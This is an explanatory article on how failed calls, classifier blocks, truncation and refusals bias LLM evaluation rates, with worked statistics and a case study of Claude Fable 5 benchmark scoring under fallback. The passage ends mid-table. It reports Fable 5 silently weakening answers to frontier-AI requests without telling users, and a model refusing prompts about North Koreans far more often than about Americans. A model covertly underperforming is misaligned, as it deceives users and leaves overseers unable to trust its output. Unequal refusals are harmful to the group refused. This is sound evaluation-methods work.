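# Handling failed calls, refusals and truncated responses without biasing experimental results

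## How model calls fail and why missing answers bias a rate

To find out how a language model behaves, researchers send it hundreds or thousands of prompts, score each answer and report a rate, such as the share of maths problems it solves or the share of requests on which it gives dangerous advice. Some answers usually go missing because a server fails, a safety filter stops the reply, or the answer is cut off at a length limit. The same run can give quite different rates depending on whether the researchers drop these cases, score them as failures, send the prompts again or let another model answer.

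Statisticians have long dealt with missing data, such as when survey respondents skip questions or patients leave clinical trials early, and have worked out when an analyst can safely ignore the gaps and when the gaps distort the result. Their reasoning applies to language models with little change. But language model answers go missing in less familiar ways, and the program that collects the data counts several of them as successes.

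### From prompt to scored answer

A study might measure how often a model gives hazardous instructions when people ask it about chemistry. The study's code sends each question to the model's provider through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another. The reply normally includes a status code from HTTP, the web's protocol: 200 for success, or a number in the 400s or 500s for an error. Anthropic's *Claude API errors*, a reference page for users of its Claude models, lists 429 for exceeding a rate limit, 500 for an internal fault and 529 for an overloaded service. A call fails if it returns an error code or if the connection drops without any code. Anthropic's software library retries failed calls twice by default, so the researcher may never see some of them.

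Providers also screen prompts with classifiers, separate programs that look for harmful content, and each provider reports a block differently. Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud, returns an error with code 400 when it blocks a prompt. In Google Cloud's *GenerateContentResponse* format, the reply to a blocked prompt has a block reason and no candidate answers. Anthropic returns a block as a normal response with code 200, and the example in its *Refusals and fallback* has an empty answer and zero output tokens. OpenAI's *Cancel a response*, part of its API reference, lists the error code "bio_policy", apparently a policy block, judging by its name, alongside "server_error" and "rate_limit_exceeded". Code that treats every error as a technical failure will therefore count some filter blocks as failed calls, and code that accepts every 200 will count others as blank answers.

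If the prompt gets through, the model writes its answer one token at a time, each about the size of a short word or part of a longer one. The response includes a stop reason, a field that records why the model stopped. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists seven values. One marks a natural end. Two mark truncation, when the answer reaches the caller's limit on output tokens or fills the context window, the total amount of text the model can handle at once. The value "refusal" marks a filter block, which can also arrive midway through an answer. The remaining three mark a stop phrase that the caller chose, a call to an outside tool, and a pause in a long series of tool calls.

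A truncated response may contain no visible text, because a reasoning model can reach its token limit before it starts the answer. These models work through a problem in hidden tokens, which count towards the same limit as the visible answer. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide written for GPT-5.5, says this reasoning can take from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. OpenAI advises newcomers to reserve at least 25,000 tokens for the reasoning and answer together.

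A status of 200 means only that the server handled the request. With streaming, where the server sends the text piece by piece as the model writes it, an error can arrive after the 200. Even a natural stop reason does not guarantee an answer. Anthropic warns that its models sometimes end their turn after two or three tokens with no content, typically just after a tool has returned its results.

Slow calls can also time out. The provider may end the call, which Anthropic usually reports with code 504, or the study's own code may stop waiting. Some networks also drop connections that are idle while the model runs. These timeouts mostly affect long answers, which tend to come from hard questions.

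The model may also decline in its own words. A written refusal would normally carry the same stop reason as any other finished answer, so a person or program has to read the text to detect it. Anthropic's stop reason "refusal" refers to the classifier's block, not to a refusal written by the model.

Finally, a grader, which may be a simple program or another language model, has to judge the answer, and it may be unable to find a verdict in the text. In *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines* (Vogelsmeier, Oliveira and colleagues, 2025), five models filled in a 44-item questionnaire on study habits, each in the role of 1,000 imaginary students. On a scale from 1 to 7, Llama 3.1-8B returned some ratings of 8 and 9, and Mistral Large returned one of 71. A grader that is itself a language model can also time out, run out of tokens or trigger a filter, which leaves a good answer unscored.

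Each attempted call thus ends in one of seven outcome categories.

| Outcome category | What happened | Typical trace in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Answered | The model finished and the grader gave a verdict | Code 200, natural stop, a score |
| Written refusal | The model declined in its own words | Code 200, natural stop, text that declines |
| Filter block | A separate classifier stopped the prompt or the answer | Code 400, or code 200 with a stop reason such as "refusal" or "content_filter"; often no text |
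| Truncated | The output reached a token limit | Code 200, stop reason "max_tokens" or status "incomplete"; partial text or none |
| Timed out | The call exceeded a time limit | Code 504, or an error from the study's own code |
| Failed call | A technical fault prevented a usable reply | Code 429, 500 or 529, a dropped connection, or an empty reply |
| Unscored | An answer exists but has no verdict | Code 200, text, no score |

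### The rate and its denominator

A rate divides one count by another. Which attempts to count in the denominator depends on what the researcher wants to know.

The chemistry study could measure either of two rates. The model rate is the share of questions on which the model would give hazardous instructions if nothing interfered. The service rate is the share on which hazardous instructions reach the customer who asked. For the service rate, a filter block counts as a "no" and stays in the denominator, because the instructions did not arrive. For the model rate, the same block is a missing answer, because it hides what the model would have said. A server error reveals little about the model or its safeguards, though it would count in a study of reliability.

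Truncation raises the same choice. If a maths test gives every model 4,000 tokens per problem as part of the task, a model that runs out has failed the problem. But if 4,000 was just the default in the researcher's code, the researcher doesn't know what the model would have answered. Written refusals are simpler. The model responded without giving hazardous instructions, so both chemistry rates include them. A researcher who removes them measures how often the model gives hazardous instructions when it agrees to help, which is a legitimate but different rate, and usually a higher one.

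Many studies calculate their rate only from the attempts that gave a usable answer, which statisticians call complete-case analysis. Using the result to estimate the model rate assumes that the missing answers would have shown the behaviour about as often as the usable ones.

### Three kinds of missingness

According to *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018), analysts before 1976 commonly assumed that gaps in their data arose totally at random. In *Inference and Missing Data*, Rubin (1976) asked when an analyst may ignore what caused the gaps, and wrote that "the practising statistician should explicitly consider the process that causes missing data". The three categories that statisticians now use go back to this paper. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) note in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* that Rubin did not use the phrase "missing completely at random". He wrote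 of missing data that are "missing at random" and observed data that are "observed at random", and the modern phrase covers both together.

The definitions use three symbols. Y is the score that an answer has or would have had, 1 if it shows the behaviour and 0 if not. X is everything the study records about a call whether or not an answer arrives, such as the topic of the prompt. R is 1 if a usable answer arrives and 0 if not.

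Answers are missing completely at random if the probability that R = 1 is the same for every call, regardless of X and Y. Van Buuren's *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* gives the example of a weighing scale whose batteries run out. The equivalent in a model study is a ten-minute outage during a run with shuffled prompts. The remaining answers are then a random sample of all the answers, so dropping the lost ones reduces precision but doesn't introduce bias.

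Answers are missing at random if, for any given X, the probability that R = 1 does not depend on Y, though it may depend on X. The name misleads many readers because the loss can be highly systematic. Van Buuren's scale fails more often on a soft surface than on a hard one, and the person using it has recorded the surface. In the chemistry study, a filter that reads only the prompts might block many questions about toxic compounds and none about cleaning products. The answers are still missing at random given the topic, as long as the blocked questions about toxic compounds would have drawn the same mix of answers as the unblocked ones. A filter that picks out the most alarming questions within the topic violates this condition.

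Answers are missing not at random if their loss depends on Y even after controlling for X. This happens when a scale fails more often under heavy objects, or when a filter blocks answers that contain hazardous instructions. Truncation can have the same effect. A model that cannot find a proof may keep writing until it reaches the length limit, so truncation removes wrong answers more often than right ones.

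Sorting real losses into these categories takes some care, as the questionnaire study shows. Vogelsmeier and colleagues requested ten imaginary students at a time, and for four of the five models the output sometimes stopped partway through a student, losing the rest of that batch. Of the 984 GPT-4o questionnaires in the data, none lacked the first rating and 137 lacked the last. The researchers classified the loss as missing completely at random, reasoning that an item's position is unrelated to the rating it would receive. They used only complete questionnaires in their main structural analyses.

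That argument is sound but incomplete. Late items can go missing more often than early ones for reasons unrelated to the ratings, and keeping only complete questionnaires gives early and late items equal weight. But the prompt also required each of a student's 44 lines to repeat the name, background, country, disability status and other details, so students with long descriptions used up tokens faster. If those students would also have given different ratings, the loss depended indirectly on the answers, and a map of the missing answers cannot rule that out.

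A statistical test on the surviving data cannot, in general, show whether answers are missing at random. *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* describes Rubin's "missing at random" condition as untestable. The condition concerns answers that nobody has, so researchers must argue for it from what they know about the filter, limit or fault that caused the gaps.

### How unequal loss shifts a rate

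The size of the bias follows from a short calculation. Suppose a study makes N calls and the true rate of the behaviour is p. Answers that show the behaviour get lost with probability f1, and all other answers with probability f0. On average Np answers would show the behaviour, and Np(1 − f1) of them arrive. Another N(1 − p) answers would not show it, and N(1 − p)(1 − f0) of those arrive. A complete-case analysis divides the first group of arrivals by all arrivals, and N cancels:

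observed rate = p(1 − f1) / [p(1 − f1) + (1 − p)(1 − f0)]

Subtracting p gives the bias itself:

bias = p(1 − p)(f0 − f1) / [p(1 − f1) + (1 − p)(1 − f0)]

The bias is zero when f1 equals f0, however many answers are missing. When the behaviour makes loss more likely, f1 exceeds f0 and the observed rate is too low. Neither formula includes the number of calls, so running more calls does not change the bias.

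**Example A.** The chemistry study makes 1,000 calls, and without a filter the model would give hazardous instructions on 20% of them. A filter that reads the answers stops 30% of the hazardous ones and 5% of the harmless ones. Real filters also stop some harmless answers, and Anthropic warns that benign work can trigger its classifiers. The filter removes 60 of the 200 hazardous answers and 40 of the 800 harmless ones, leaving 140 hazardous and 760 harmless. The researcher receives these 900 answers and reports a hazardous rate of 140/900, or 15.6%.

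The standard error, which measures how much the rate varies by chance alone, is √(0.156 × 0.844 / 900), or about 1.2 percentage points. The 95% interval therefore runs from 13.2% to 17.9% and misses the true rate of 20%. With 10,000 calls, the interval would shrink to about three-quarters of a percentage point on either side of the same wrong figure.

The error can also make a model look more accurate than it is. If the true accuracy on a maths test is 60%, and a token limit cuts off 2% of the answers that would have been right and 20% of those that would have been wrong, the formula gives an observed accuracy of 64.8%.

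**Example B.** This time the filter reads only the prompt. Of the 1,000 prompts, 500 concern household chemistry. The filter blocks none of these, and the model answers 10% of them with hazardous instructions. The other 500 concern toxic compounds. The model would answer 30% of these with hazardous instructions, and the filter blocks 40% of the 500 regardless of what the answer would have been. The true rate over all prompts is again 20%. The researcher receives 500 answers on household chemistry, 50 of them hazardous, and 300 on toxic compounds, 90 of them hazardous. Dropping the blocked calls gives 140/800, or 17.5%.

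The surviving answers give the correct rate within each topic. The combined rate is wrong because toxic compounds make up half of the questions but only three-eighths of the answers. A researcher who has recorded the topics can recover the correct rate of 20% by weighting each topic by its share of the questions.

The log in Example A does not allow such a repair, because nothing in it separates the prompts that led to hazardous answers from the rest. Yet the combined totals in the two examples are similar. Example B also loses 60 of the 200 hazardous answers, along with 140 of the 800 harmless ones, and the formula gives 17.5% when f1 = 0.30 and f0 = 0.175. A researcher who kept only the totals could not tell which loss was correctable.

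### False differences between two conditions

Most studies compare rates between two models or two versions of a prompt. If the two sides lose answers unequally, the comparison can show a difference where none exists. Suppose the chemistry team tests whether new standing instructions make the model safer or more dangerous, and the true rate of hazardous answers is 20% under both the old and the new instructions. Under the old instructions, answers are lost as in Example A. Under the new ones, the model words its answers differently, so the filter no longer recognises the hazardous ones and stops 5% of hazardous and non-hazardous answers alike. The team receives 950 answers under the new instructions, 190 of them hazardous, and finds a rate of 20.0%, up from 15.6%. The gap of 4.4 points has a standard error of about 1.8 points and a p-value of about 0.01 in an ordinary significance test. The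 team would wrongly conclude that the new instructions had made the model more dangerous.

You would not catch the error by checking that both conditions lost the same number of calls. If the filter stopped 10% of both kinds of answer under the new instructions, each condition would lose 100 calls and the observed rates would still be 20.0% and 15.6%. Missing answers can also hide a real difference. If the true rate under the old instructions had been 25%, the loss rates in Example A would have lowered the observed rate to 19.7%, close to the 20.0% observed under the new instructions.

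The odds of a behaviour are the number of answers that show it divided by the number that do not. If a fraction f1 of the first group and f0 of the second are lost, the odds are multiplied by (1 − f1)/(1 − f0). When f1 and f0 are the same in both conditions, both odds change by the same factor, so the ratio between them is still correct even though each rate is wrong. But changing the model or prompt often alters the length and wording of answers, which changes f1 and f0.

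### Worst-case bounds

A researcher who cannot defend any assumption about the lost answers can still calculate how much they could matter. The economist Charles Manski developed this approach into a field called partial identification, which starts with what the data imply when the analyst assumes nothing about the missing part. For a rate, the worst-case lower bound counts every lost answer as not showing the behaviour, and the upper bound counts every lost answer as showing it. In Example A, the bounds are 140/1,000, or 14%, and 240/1,000, or 24%. The true rate among the 1,000 calls must lie between them.

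| | Example A | Example B |
|---|---|---|
| Calls made | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Answers lost | 100 | 200 |
| True rate | 20% | 20% |
| Rate after dropping lost answers | 15.6% | 17.5% |
| Lower bound: no lost answer shows the behaviour | 14% | 14% |
| Upper bound: every lost answer shows it | 24% | 34% |

The distance between the bounds equals the share of calls that the study lost. If a study loses 1% of its calls, no pattern of loss can move the rate by more than one percentage point, so why they went missing hardly matters. The bounds in Example B are wide because they ignore the topics, which there hold all the information needed to correct the rate. Bounds also leave out chance variation, so a claim about how the model would behave on other prompts of the same kind must allow for sampling error at both ends.

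A study that scores every missing answer as a failure reports the lower bound on the model's success rate. The same figure may be the exact rate for the service, if the losses are part of how the service works. In Example A, 14% is the exact share of questions on which hazardous instructions got past the filter.

Less drastic assumptions lie between the two extremes. For data missing not at random, van Buuren recommends looking for more information about the cause of the loss or running what-if analyses. In Example A, if k of the 100 lost answers were hazardous, the true rate is (140 + k)/1,000. Dropping the lost answers amounts to setting k at about 16, but the actual number was 60. A researcher who knows that the filter exists to stop hazardous answers has good reason to think 16 is too low, even without knowing the right figure.

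In the comparison of old and new instructions, the bounds are 14% to 24% under the old ones and 19% to 24% under the new. The change in the rate is therefore between a fall of 5 percentage points and a rise of 10. That range includes no change, whatever the p-value from the remaining answers.

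## Claude Fable 5: blocked questions scored as wrong, dropped or answered by another model

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then the most capable model it had made generally available, with classifiers that stop many requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Firms that test new models ran it on their benchmarks and found that the classifiers blocked large parts of some of them. Each firm had to decide how to score a blocked question. On one science test, that decision moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th.

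Anthropic tuned the classifiers cautiously so that it could release the model sooner, accepting that they would sometimes block harmless requests. It estimated that the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. It offered Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of the safeguards lifted, to a small group of approved organisations. The independent testers had no access to Mythos 5, which could have supplied many of the answers missing from the Fable 5 tests.

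### How the API reports a block

The response to a blocked request has the stop reason "refusal" and a "stop_details" record, in which Anthropic categorizes the policy area that triggered the classifier. The named categories are "cyber", "bio", "frontier_llm" (help with building competing AI models), "reasoning_extraction" (prompts that ask the model to write out its internal reasoning) and "general_harms". If a block fits none of these, the category is null and stays null. Code that identifies blocks by category will miss these cases, so a study should count blocks by stop reason and use the category only to sort them.

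If a block interrupts an answer, Anthropic advises users to discard the partial text. A grader that receives it anyway will probably mark it wrong, which makes the block look like a mistake by the model. Researchers who submit requests in batches for later processing can also miss a block, because a blocked item comes back with the result type "succeeded".

The reasoning category is a particular problem for research because many studies tell the model to think in a marked scratchpad before it answers, and Anthropic lists scratchpads among the common causes of these blocks. If a team compares prompts with and without a scratchpad, the filter may remove answers only from the scratchpad condition.

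At launch, one of Fable 5's safeguards left no trace in the response. Fortune (2026) reported a backlash among AI researchers over a paragraph in the model's 319-page system card, the document in which Anthropic describes its safety tests. According to the developer Simon Willison's summary, the model would identify requests aimed at developing frontier language models and "limit effectiveness" without notifying the user. A study's log would have shown a weakened answer with code 200, a natural stop and a score, like any other answer, so a researcher couldn't have identified the affected answers to bound or reweight the loss. Anthropic apologised later that month, began sending such requests visibly to an older model, and rewrote the system card to match.

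### Fallback to a second model

A fallback model can often answer a blocked request. For Fable 5, this was Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model at the time. Anthropic's own apps switched automatically. On the API, the caller has to request the switch, either by setting the "fallbacks" parameter to "default", which lets Anthropic choose the model, or by naming up to three models. Only a classifier's block triggers the switch, so the caller still gets an error if Fable 5 is overloaded.

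In the response to a rerouted request, the "model" field names the model that produced the returned message, a "fallback" block in the content marks the handover, and "usage.iterations" lists every attempt, including the one that the classifier stopped. If the classifier stops a streamed answer midway, the second model continues from the text that the first has already written. Without streaming, the API leaves out the first model's text and the second model starts afresh, so the choice of whether to stream can change the answer.

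Longer conversations are harder to log because of a feature Anthropic calls sticky routing. For about an hour after a conversation falls back, the API sends later turns straight to the model that took over, without trying Fable 5 again. If an agent (a model that uses software tools to work through a task) needs 40 turns to repair a server and the classifier blocks the third, Fable 5 writes two turns and Opus 4.8 may write the other 38. The later turns carry no "fallback" block, since no model declined them, so a script that counts these blocks will find only one. The "model" field and the usage list still correctly identify which model wrote each turn.

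The API identifies a conversation by a hash of its opening content. If a researcher samples the same conversation many times, one block may therefore send a whole run of later samples to the fallback model. The samples would then not be independent, and the usual standard error would be too small.

If the second model is overloaded, the API returns the original block, so the same evaluation can contain more blocks and fewer answers from that model when the service is busy. An agent that calls other models from inside its tools needs a separate fallback setting for each of those calls. Inspect, testing software from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), can turn fallback on and record which model produced each response.

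### The scores of June 2026

*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, compares how the first independent testers handled the blocks. Artificial Analysis (2026), which had tested Fable 5 before its release, switched on fallback, so that Opus 4.8 took over on blocked tasks, and published one score combining both models' results. Fable 5 took first place on the firm's Intelligence Index, which combines ten benchmarks, with a score of 64.9, nearly five points ahead of the best model from any other company. Opus 4.8 took over on about 8% of the tasks, mostly science questions. The share was 9% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions, and 2% on GDPval-AA, the firm's test of practical work tasks.

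A rough calculation shows how much the fallback could have affected the score on Humanity's Last Exam. The blended score was 53%, a little over seven points above the roughly 45% that Opus 4.8 had scored on its own. If Opus 4.8 did as well on the blocked questions as on the whole test, it contributed about 4 of the 53 points. Scoring the blocked questions as failures would then give about 49%, and dropping them would give about 54%. Fable 5 stays ahead either way, though its lead shrinks by about half if blocked questions count as failures. Under that scoring, the lead would disappear only if Opus 4.8 had answered nearly all of the blocked questions correctly, which is unlikely because it got fewer than half right on the whole test.

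Vals AI, another testing firm, published two sets of scores. In the first, reported in its *Claude Fable 5* (2026), Opus 4.8 answered whatever Fable 5 would not. The firm said it did this because Fable 5 had a high refusal rate on biology and cybersecurity. The second set counted every block as a failure. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that this lowered the overall Vals Index only slightly, from 75.14% to 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, the score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and the rank from second to 94th.

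The firm's two GPQA scores also give a range for how many questions the classifiers blocked. The scores differ by 37.6% of the questions, all of which Opus 4.8 answered correctly, so the classifiers blocked at least that many. Fable 5 itself answered 55.6% correctly, so they blocked at most 44.4%. In Vals AI's *Claude Opus 4.8*, the older model alone scores 92.42% on the same test. If it was equally accurate on the blocked questions, the classifiers blocked about 41% of the test, and Fable 5 got about 94% of the rest right.

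On that estimate, Fable 5 alone, Opus 4.8 alone and the two together all score between 92% and 94%, with a standard error of about two points. The blended score therefore doesn't show which model is better at science. The lower score is no better as a measure of ability, because it mostly reflects how many questions fell in subjects that the classifiers block.

Fallbacks were harder to handle in Agents' Last Exam because the other model often took over partway through a task. The benchmark is led by UC Berkeley RDI and the RDI Foundation and has tasks from 55 sub-industries, according to Snorkel AI, which helps fund it. The evaluators ran Fable 5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software, which recorded each switch in a separate log event, not in the answer. They therefore had to search the logs to find out which tasks Fable 5 had completed alone. They reported that it refused about 35%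 of the tasks.

They then compared the models in two ways. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the untouched tasks, which it had done without help, compared with 23.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 15.8% for Opus 4.8. On the composite measure, which includes tasks that Opus 4.8 finished or did entirely, Fable 5 passed 22.0% and GPT-5.5 passed 24.0%. The results on untouched tasks suggest that Fable 5 was well ahead of Opus 4.8, its substitute, a difference that could not be seen in the GPQA scores.

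The pass rate on the diverted tasks was 17.6%, which does not quite fit the other figures. If 35% of the tasks had been diverted, the composite, a weighted average of 22.8% and 17.6%, would be 21.0%. A composite of 22.0% implies that only about 15% were diverted. The evaluators may have used different denominators for the refusal rate and the pass rates, and a table of counts would have shown whether they did.

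In the extreme case, a blended score may include no work by the model it is named after. A chart in *Claude's Benchmark Problems* shows a 100% fallback rate on ProgramBench, a coding test. *How Fable 5 Refused All 200 Questions Yet Still Ranked First*, a reposted article on BestHub and so a weaker source, reports that the Fable 5 entry still ranked first, which would mean that Opus 4.8 earned the top score.

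The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, published no score for Fable 5 because it declined to run its verified tests on the model. Anthropic required all Fable 5 users to let the company keep their prompts for 30 days, and the foundation did not want to expose its private questions.

### Two results for Fable 5.1

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026. Vals AI again published scores with and without fallback in *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), this time using both Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as substitutes. It also gave the number of tasks affected on two benchmarks, SRE Bench and Terminal-Bench 2.1. SRE Bench is named after site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running. Terminal-Bench 2.1 tests whether an agent can complete tasks by typing commands into a computer.

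Vals AI published the scores as percentages, so the numbers of solved tasks below are calculated from them. Only one whole number fits each percentage. On SRE Bench, for example, 22.90% of 262 tasks is 60 tasks, and 10.69% is 28.

| | SRE Bench | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks attempted | 262 | 267 |
| Tasks that used a fallback | 195 | 23 |
| Score with fallback answers included | 60/262 = 22.9% | 227/267 = 85.0% |
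| Score with fallback tasks as failures | 28/262 = 10.7% | 211/267 = 79.0% |
| Score with fallback tasks dropped | 28/67 = 41.8% | 211/244 = 86.5% |
| Worst-case bounds for Fable 5.1 without blocks | 10.7% to 85.1% | 79.0% to 87.6% |

The upper bound counts every fallback task as solved, which gives (28 + 195)/262, or 85.1%, on SRE Bench. The standard error of the blended SRE Bench score is 2.6 points, so the choice between scoring fallback tasks as wrong (10.7%) and dropping them (41.8%) matters far more than chance. On Terminal-Bench, the bounds are less than nine points apart, so a reader can say with some confidence that Fable 5.1 solves about four-fifths of the tasks or more.

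The 41.8% may not reflect Fable 5.1's real ability at this work, because the 67 tasks that the classifiers let through may have been easier or harder than the other 195, and we can't tell which from the scores. Of the 195 tasks that used a fallback, 32 succeeded (16%). The blocked tasks may have been harder, the Opus models may be weaker, or the second model may have had trouble continuing a task that another model had started. On Terminal-Bench, fallback tasks also had a lower success rate, at 16 of 23 (70%) compared with 86.5% for the others.

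A tester could distinguish between these explanations by running the fallback model, Opus 5, alone on the entire benchmark. If it also did much worse on the 195 blocked tasks than on the 67, the blocked tasks were probably harder. If it did equally well on both, they were probably similar in difficulty, and dropping the blocked tasks would be easier to defend. A task that is hard for one model may be easy for another, so the test is imperfect, but it uses results on the blocked tasks that would be lost by dropping them.

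The fallback also affected results outside security work. Counting fallback tasks as failures lowered Fable 5.1's score on Legal Research Bench by about one percentage point, from 55.29% to 54.33%.

### Which tasks the classifiers block

LatchBio, which makes software for biologists, ran Fable 5.1 on its biology benchmarks the day the model was released and recorded 10,552 runs. It counts a run as a refusal if either the model or a classifier stopped it, and attributes many of the refusals to the classifiers. Refusals depended heavily on the subject. Tasks on pathogens, such as how a virus escapes immunity, were almost always refused, as were all of the long tasks. Fable 5.1 never refused tasks on model organisms such as zebrafish and mice, and it seldom refused to write routine data-processing code.

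Subjects are easy to record, but weighting by subject, as in the invented example of household chemistry and toxic compounds, can correct the loss only if some answers survive in every subject. Statisticians call this condition positivity. If the log contains no answers to the pathogen tasks, no weight can recover them. On TxBench-PP, one of LatchBio's benchmarks, Fable 5.1 answered 7 of 100 tasks, so the worst-case bounds are 93 points apart, and a score based on those seven would be little better than anecdotal evidence. LatchBio found it difficult to compare Fable 5.1 with Opus 5 numerically, because the samples had shrunk and the remaining problems differed in difficulty, so it described individual improvements in reasoning instead.

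Refusal rates also depended on the agent software. On SpatialBench-Verified, Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time when LatchBio ran it in Pi and 16.8% of the time in Claude Code. It refused more often in Pi on every benchmark that LatchBio tested. Opus 5 had refused less often in Pi on everything except biosecurity tasks, so a tester can't correct for the software with a fixed adjustment.

The timing of the blocks suggests why the setup matters. On the biosecurity benchmarks, most blocks came almost immediately, which suggests that a classifier reacted to the prompt. On the others, most came after the analysis had begun. In the median case, the model had written about 1,900 tokens and run four commands, and in 40% of these runs it had opened an .h5ad file, a format for biological data. LatchBio suspects that the raw data triggered the classifier.

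If LatchBio is right, whether a run is blocked depends on what the model does as well as on what the researcher asks. A run in which the model goes straight to the relevant data might be blocked, while one in which it doesn't might be allowed to finish and fail. The answers would then be missing not at random even within a single subject, and dropping the blocked runs would understate the model's ability. LatchBio's figures don't establish that this happened, but they make it hard to assume that it didn't.

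Anthropic charges customers for some requests that it blocks before the model has written anything, including those in the "bio" category, on the grounds that it measures few false positives there. LatchBio, however, saw blocks on work with no obvious danger, such as interpreting how variants in a person's genes affect their response to a drug. Both observations can be true, because the harmless biology requests that the classifier blocks may be a tiny fraction of everything people send to Anthropic and still be most of what a biology company sends.

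### What each score measures

The blended score is useful to a company that plans to use Fable 5 with fallback, because it measures the quality of the answers the company will get from either model. For that purpose, a correct answer should count as correct even if it came from Opus 4.8. The score applies only to customers who use the same fallback, so it is a poor guide for anyone who sends requests in batches, where server-side fallback does not work. It also cannot support claims about Fable 5 itself. A researcher who used blended answers to study the model's honesty or political opinions would be describing a mixture of two models, in proportions that vary with the subject.

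Counting blocks as failures gives the rate at which Fable 5 delivers a correct answer unaided. This figure suits a customer who has no fallback, and it is a lower bound on what the model could score without blocks. But it treats blocked questions as ones the model couldn't answer. A reader who saw only the 55.56% on GPQA Diamond would think that Fable 5 was worse at science than 93 other models. The rule is also harsh on agent tasks, because a block counts as a failure even if Fable 5 had already done most of the work.

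Dropping the blocked tasks measures how well Fable 5 does on the tasks it is allowed to finish. The comparison with other models is fair only if they are scored on the same tasks, as on Agents' Last Exam. Even then, extending the result to the blocked subjects requires an assumption about how the model would have done on them.

The best way to measure what the model can do is to run it without the classifiers. Anthropic can do this with Mythos, and its comparisons show roughly how much the classifiers affect scores. Digital Applied (2026), summarizing the system card, reports that Fable 5 scored slightly below Mythos 5 almost everywhere, and that 20.9% of its Terminal-Bench trials fell back to Opus 4.8 partway through. For the next versions, *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) found a 5.1-point gap on Terminal-Bench between Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic attributed to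 its cyber safeguards.

That gap is wider than Vals AI's results would allow. In the firm's run, only 7 of 267 tasks fell back to another model and failed, so removing the classifiers could have raised the blended score by at most 2.6 points. The two organisations may have used different agent software or scored blocks differently. A worst-case bound applies only to the run that produced it, since another setup can lose more tasks. A Mythos score also describes a product that most people can't buy. Statisticians who run clinical trials face a similar choice when patients switch drugs midway, and their estimand framework requires them to state beforehand which effect they want to measure.

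All of these scores can change while the model stays the same, because Anthropic can adjust the classifiers at any time. It suspended access to Fable 5 in June and restored it in July with additional safeguards. According to paddo, the weights had not changed and a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8, though many users thought the model had become less capable. Mercor tested both releases on its APEX benchmarks. In the software engineering benchmark, the score fell from 69.67% to 50.33% on debugging tasks and by two points on integration tasks. On APEX-Agents, it went from 43.6% to 43.3%, well within the margin of error. Without a date and a fallback rate, a reader would mistake the drop in debugging for a loss of skill.

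By the autumn, at least one tester, Artificial Analysis, had largely settled on using Anthropic's default fallback. It did so for Fable 5.1 in September and reported that the substitute models had written about 4% of the output tokens. This figure isn't comparable with the 8% for Fable 5 in June, which was a share of tasks, or with Anthropic's 5%, which was a share of sessions. If Opus writes one short turn out of fifty in an agent task, the whole task counts towards the share of tasks, but only that turn's few tokens count towards the share of tokens.

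Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November, and its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement, with one underlying model and stronger safeguards on the public version. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* ranks it first with a score of 65 and lists it as "Max, Default Fallback". This label is better than a bare model name because it shows that a second model may have written some of the answers. Readers also need the fallback rate for each benchmark to judge how much that matters. For the earlier versions, the rate ranged from 2% of tasks on GDPval-AA to 100% on ProgramBench.

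## Refusals removed before a bias audit

Researchers have to find written refusals in the text, because these don't come with a stop reason that can be counted, as Fable 5's filter blocks did. Researchers who study social bias often delete refusals before scoring, because a reply such as "I can't assist with that request" seems to contain nothing to score. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (Kashif, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) found that this step removed strong evidence of unequal treatment, because one model had refused prompts about North Koreans about twice as often as matching prompts about Americans. When the researchers put the refusals back, three of their seven tools reported less bias against North Koreans, and none detected the unequal refusals.

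### What the filter removed

Each prompt describes an American or a North Korean with one of six mental health descriptions, in one of five situations, making 60 combinations. The first dataset contains attitude prompts ("declarative" in the paper), which are about how the model would feel about a situation such as working with this person or having them marry into the family. The second contains action prompts ("operational" in the paper), which are about what someone should do, for example about housing assistance. Each combination had two wordings, and three small models responded to both: Gemma 3 (4.3 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 (8 billion) and Mistral (7.2 billion). Each dataset therefore has 360 responses, 60 from each model for each nationality.

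The filter flagged a response as a refusal if it contained "I cannot", "I can't" or "I'm not able", or if it was shorter than 50 characters. The researchers read all 67 flagged responses to the attitude prompts and confirmed 63 as refusals. The filter also flagged 91 responses to the action prompts. The researchers accepted 90 of these without reading each one, because every attitude response that opened with one of the filter's phrases had been a refusal. All 154 refusals came from Llama 3.1.

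| | Refused, North Korean | Refused, American | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude prompts | 43 of 60 | 20 of 60 | 2.15 (1.52 to 3.31) |
| Action prompts | 58 of 60 | 33 of 60 | 1.76 (1.51 to 2.07) |

Llama refused 55% of the American action prompts, so the ratio for action prompts could not have gone above 1.82 even if it had refused every North Korean one. The lower ratio therefore doesn't mean that Llama treated the two groups more equally on those prompts. The gap in answers was wider on action prompts, where Llama answered 27 American and 2 North Korean prompts, than on attitude prompts, where it answered 40 and 17.

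### Why putting the refusals back did not reveal the gap

Kashif and colleagues scored the responses with seven instruments. Bias-Lexicon is a list of 2,122 terms associated with bias, HurtLex is a dictionary of hateful words, and toxic-bert is a classifier trained on toxic comments. The other four are language models used as judges: Llama 3.1, Mistral and two sizes of Gemma 3. For each instrument, they divided the North Korean score or flag rate by the American one, so a ratio above 1 means more measured bias in responses about North Koreans. They did this first for the answers alone and then with the refusals included.

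| Instrument | Share of refusals flagged (attitude, action) | Ratio on attitude prompts, without and with refusals | Ratio on action prompts, without and with refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
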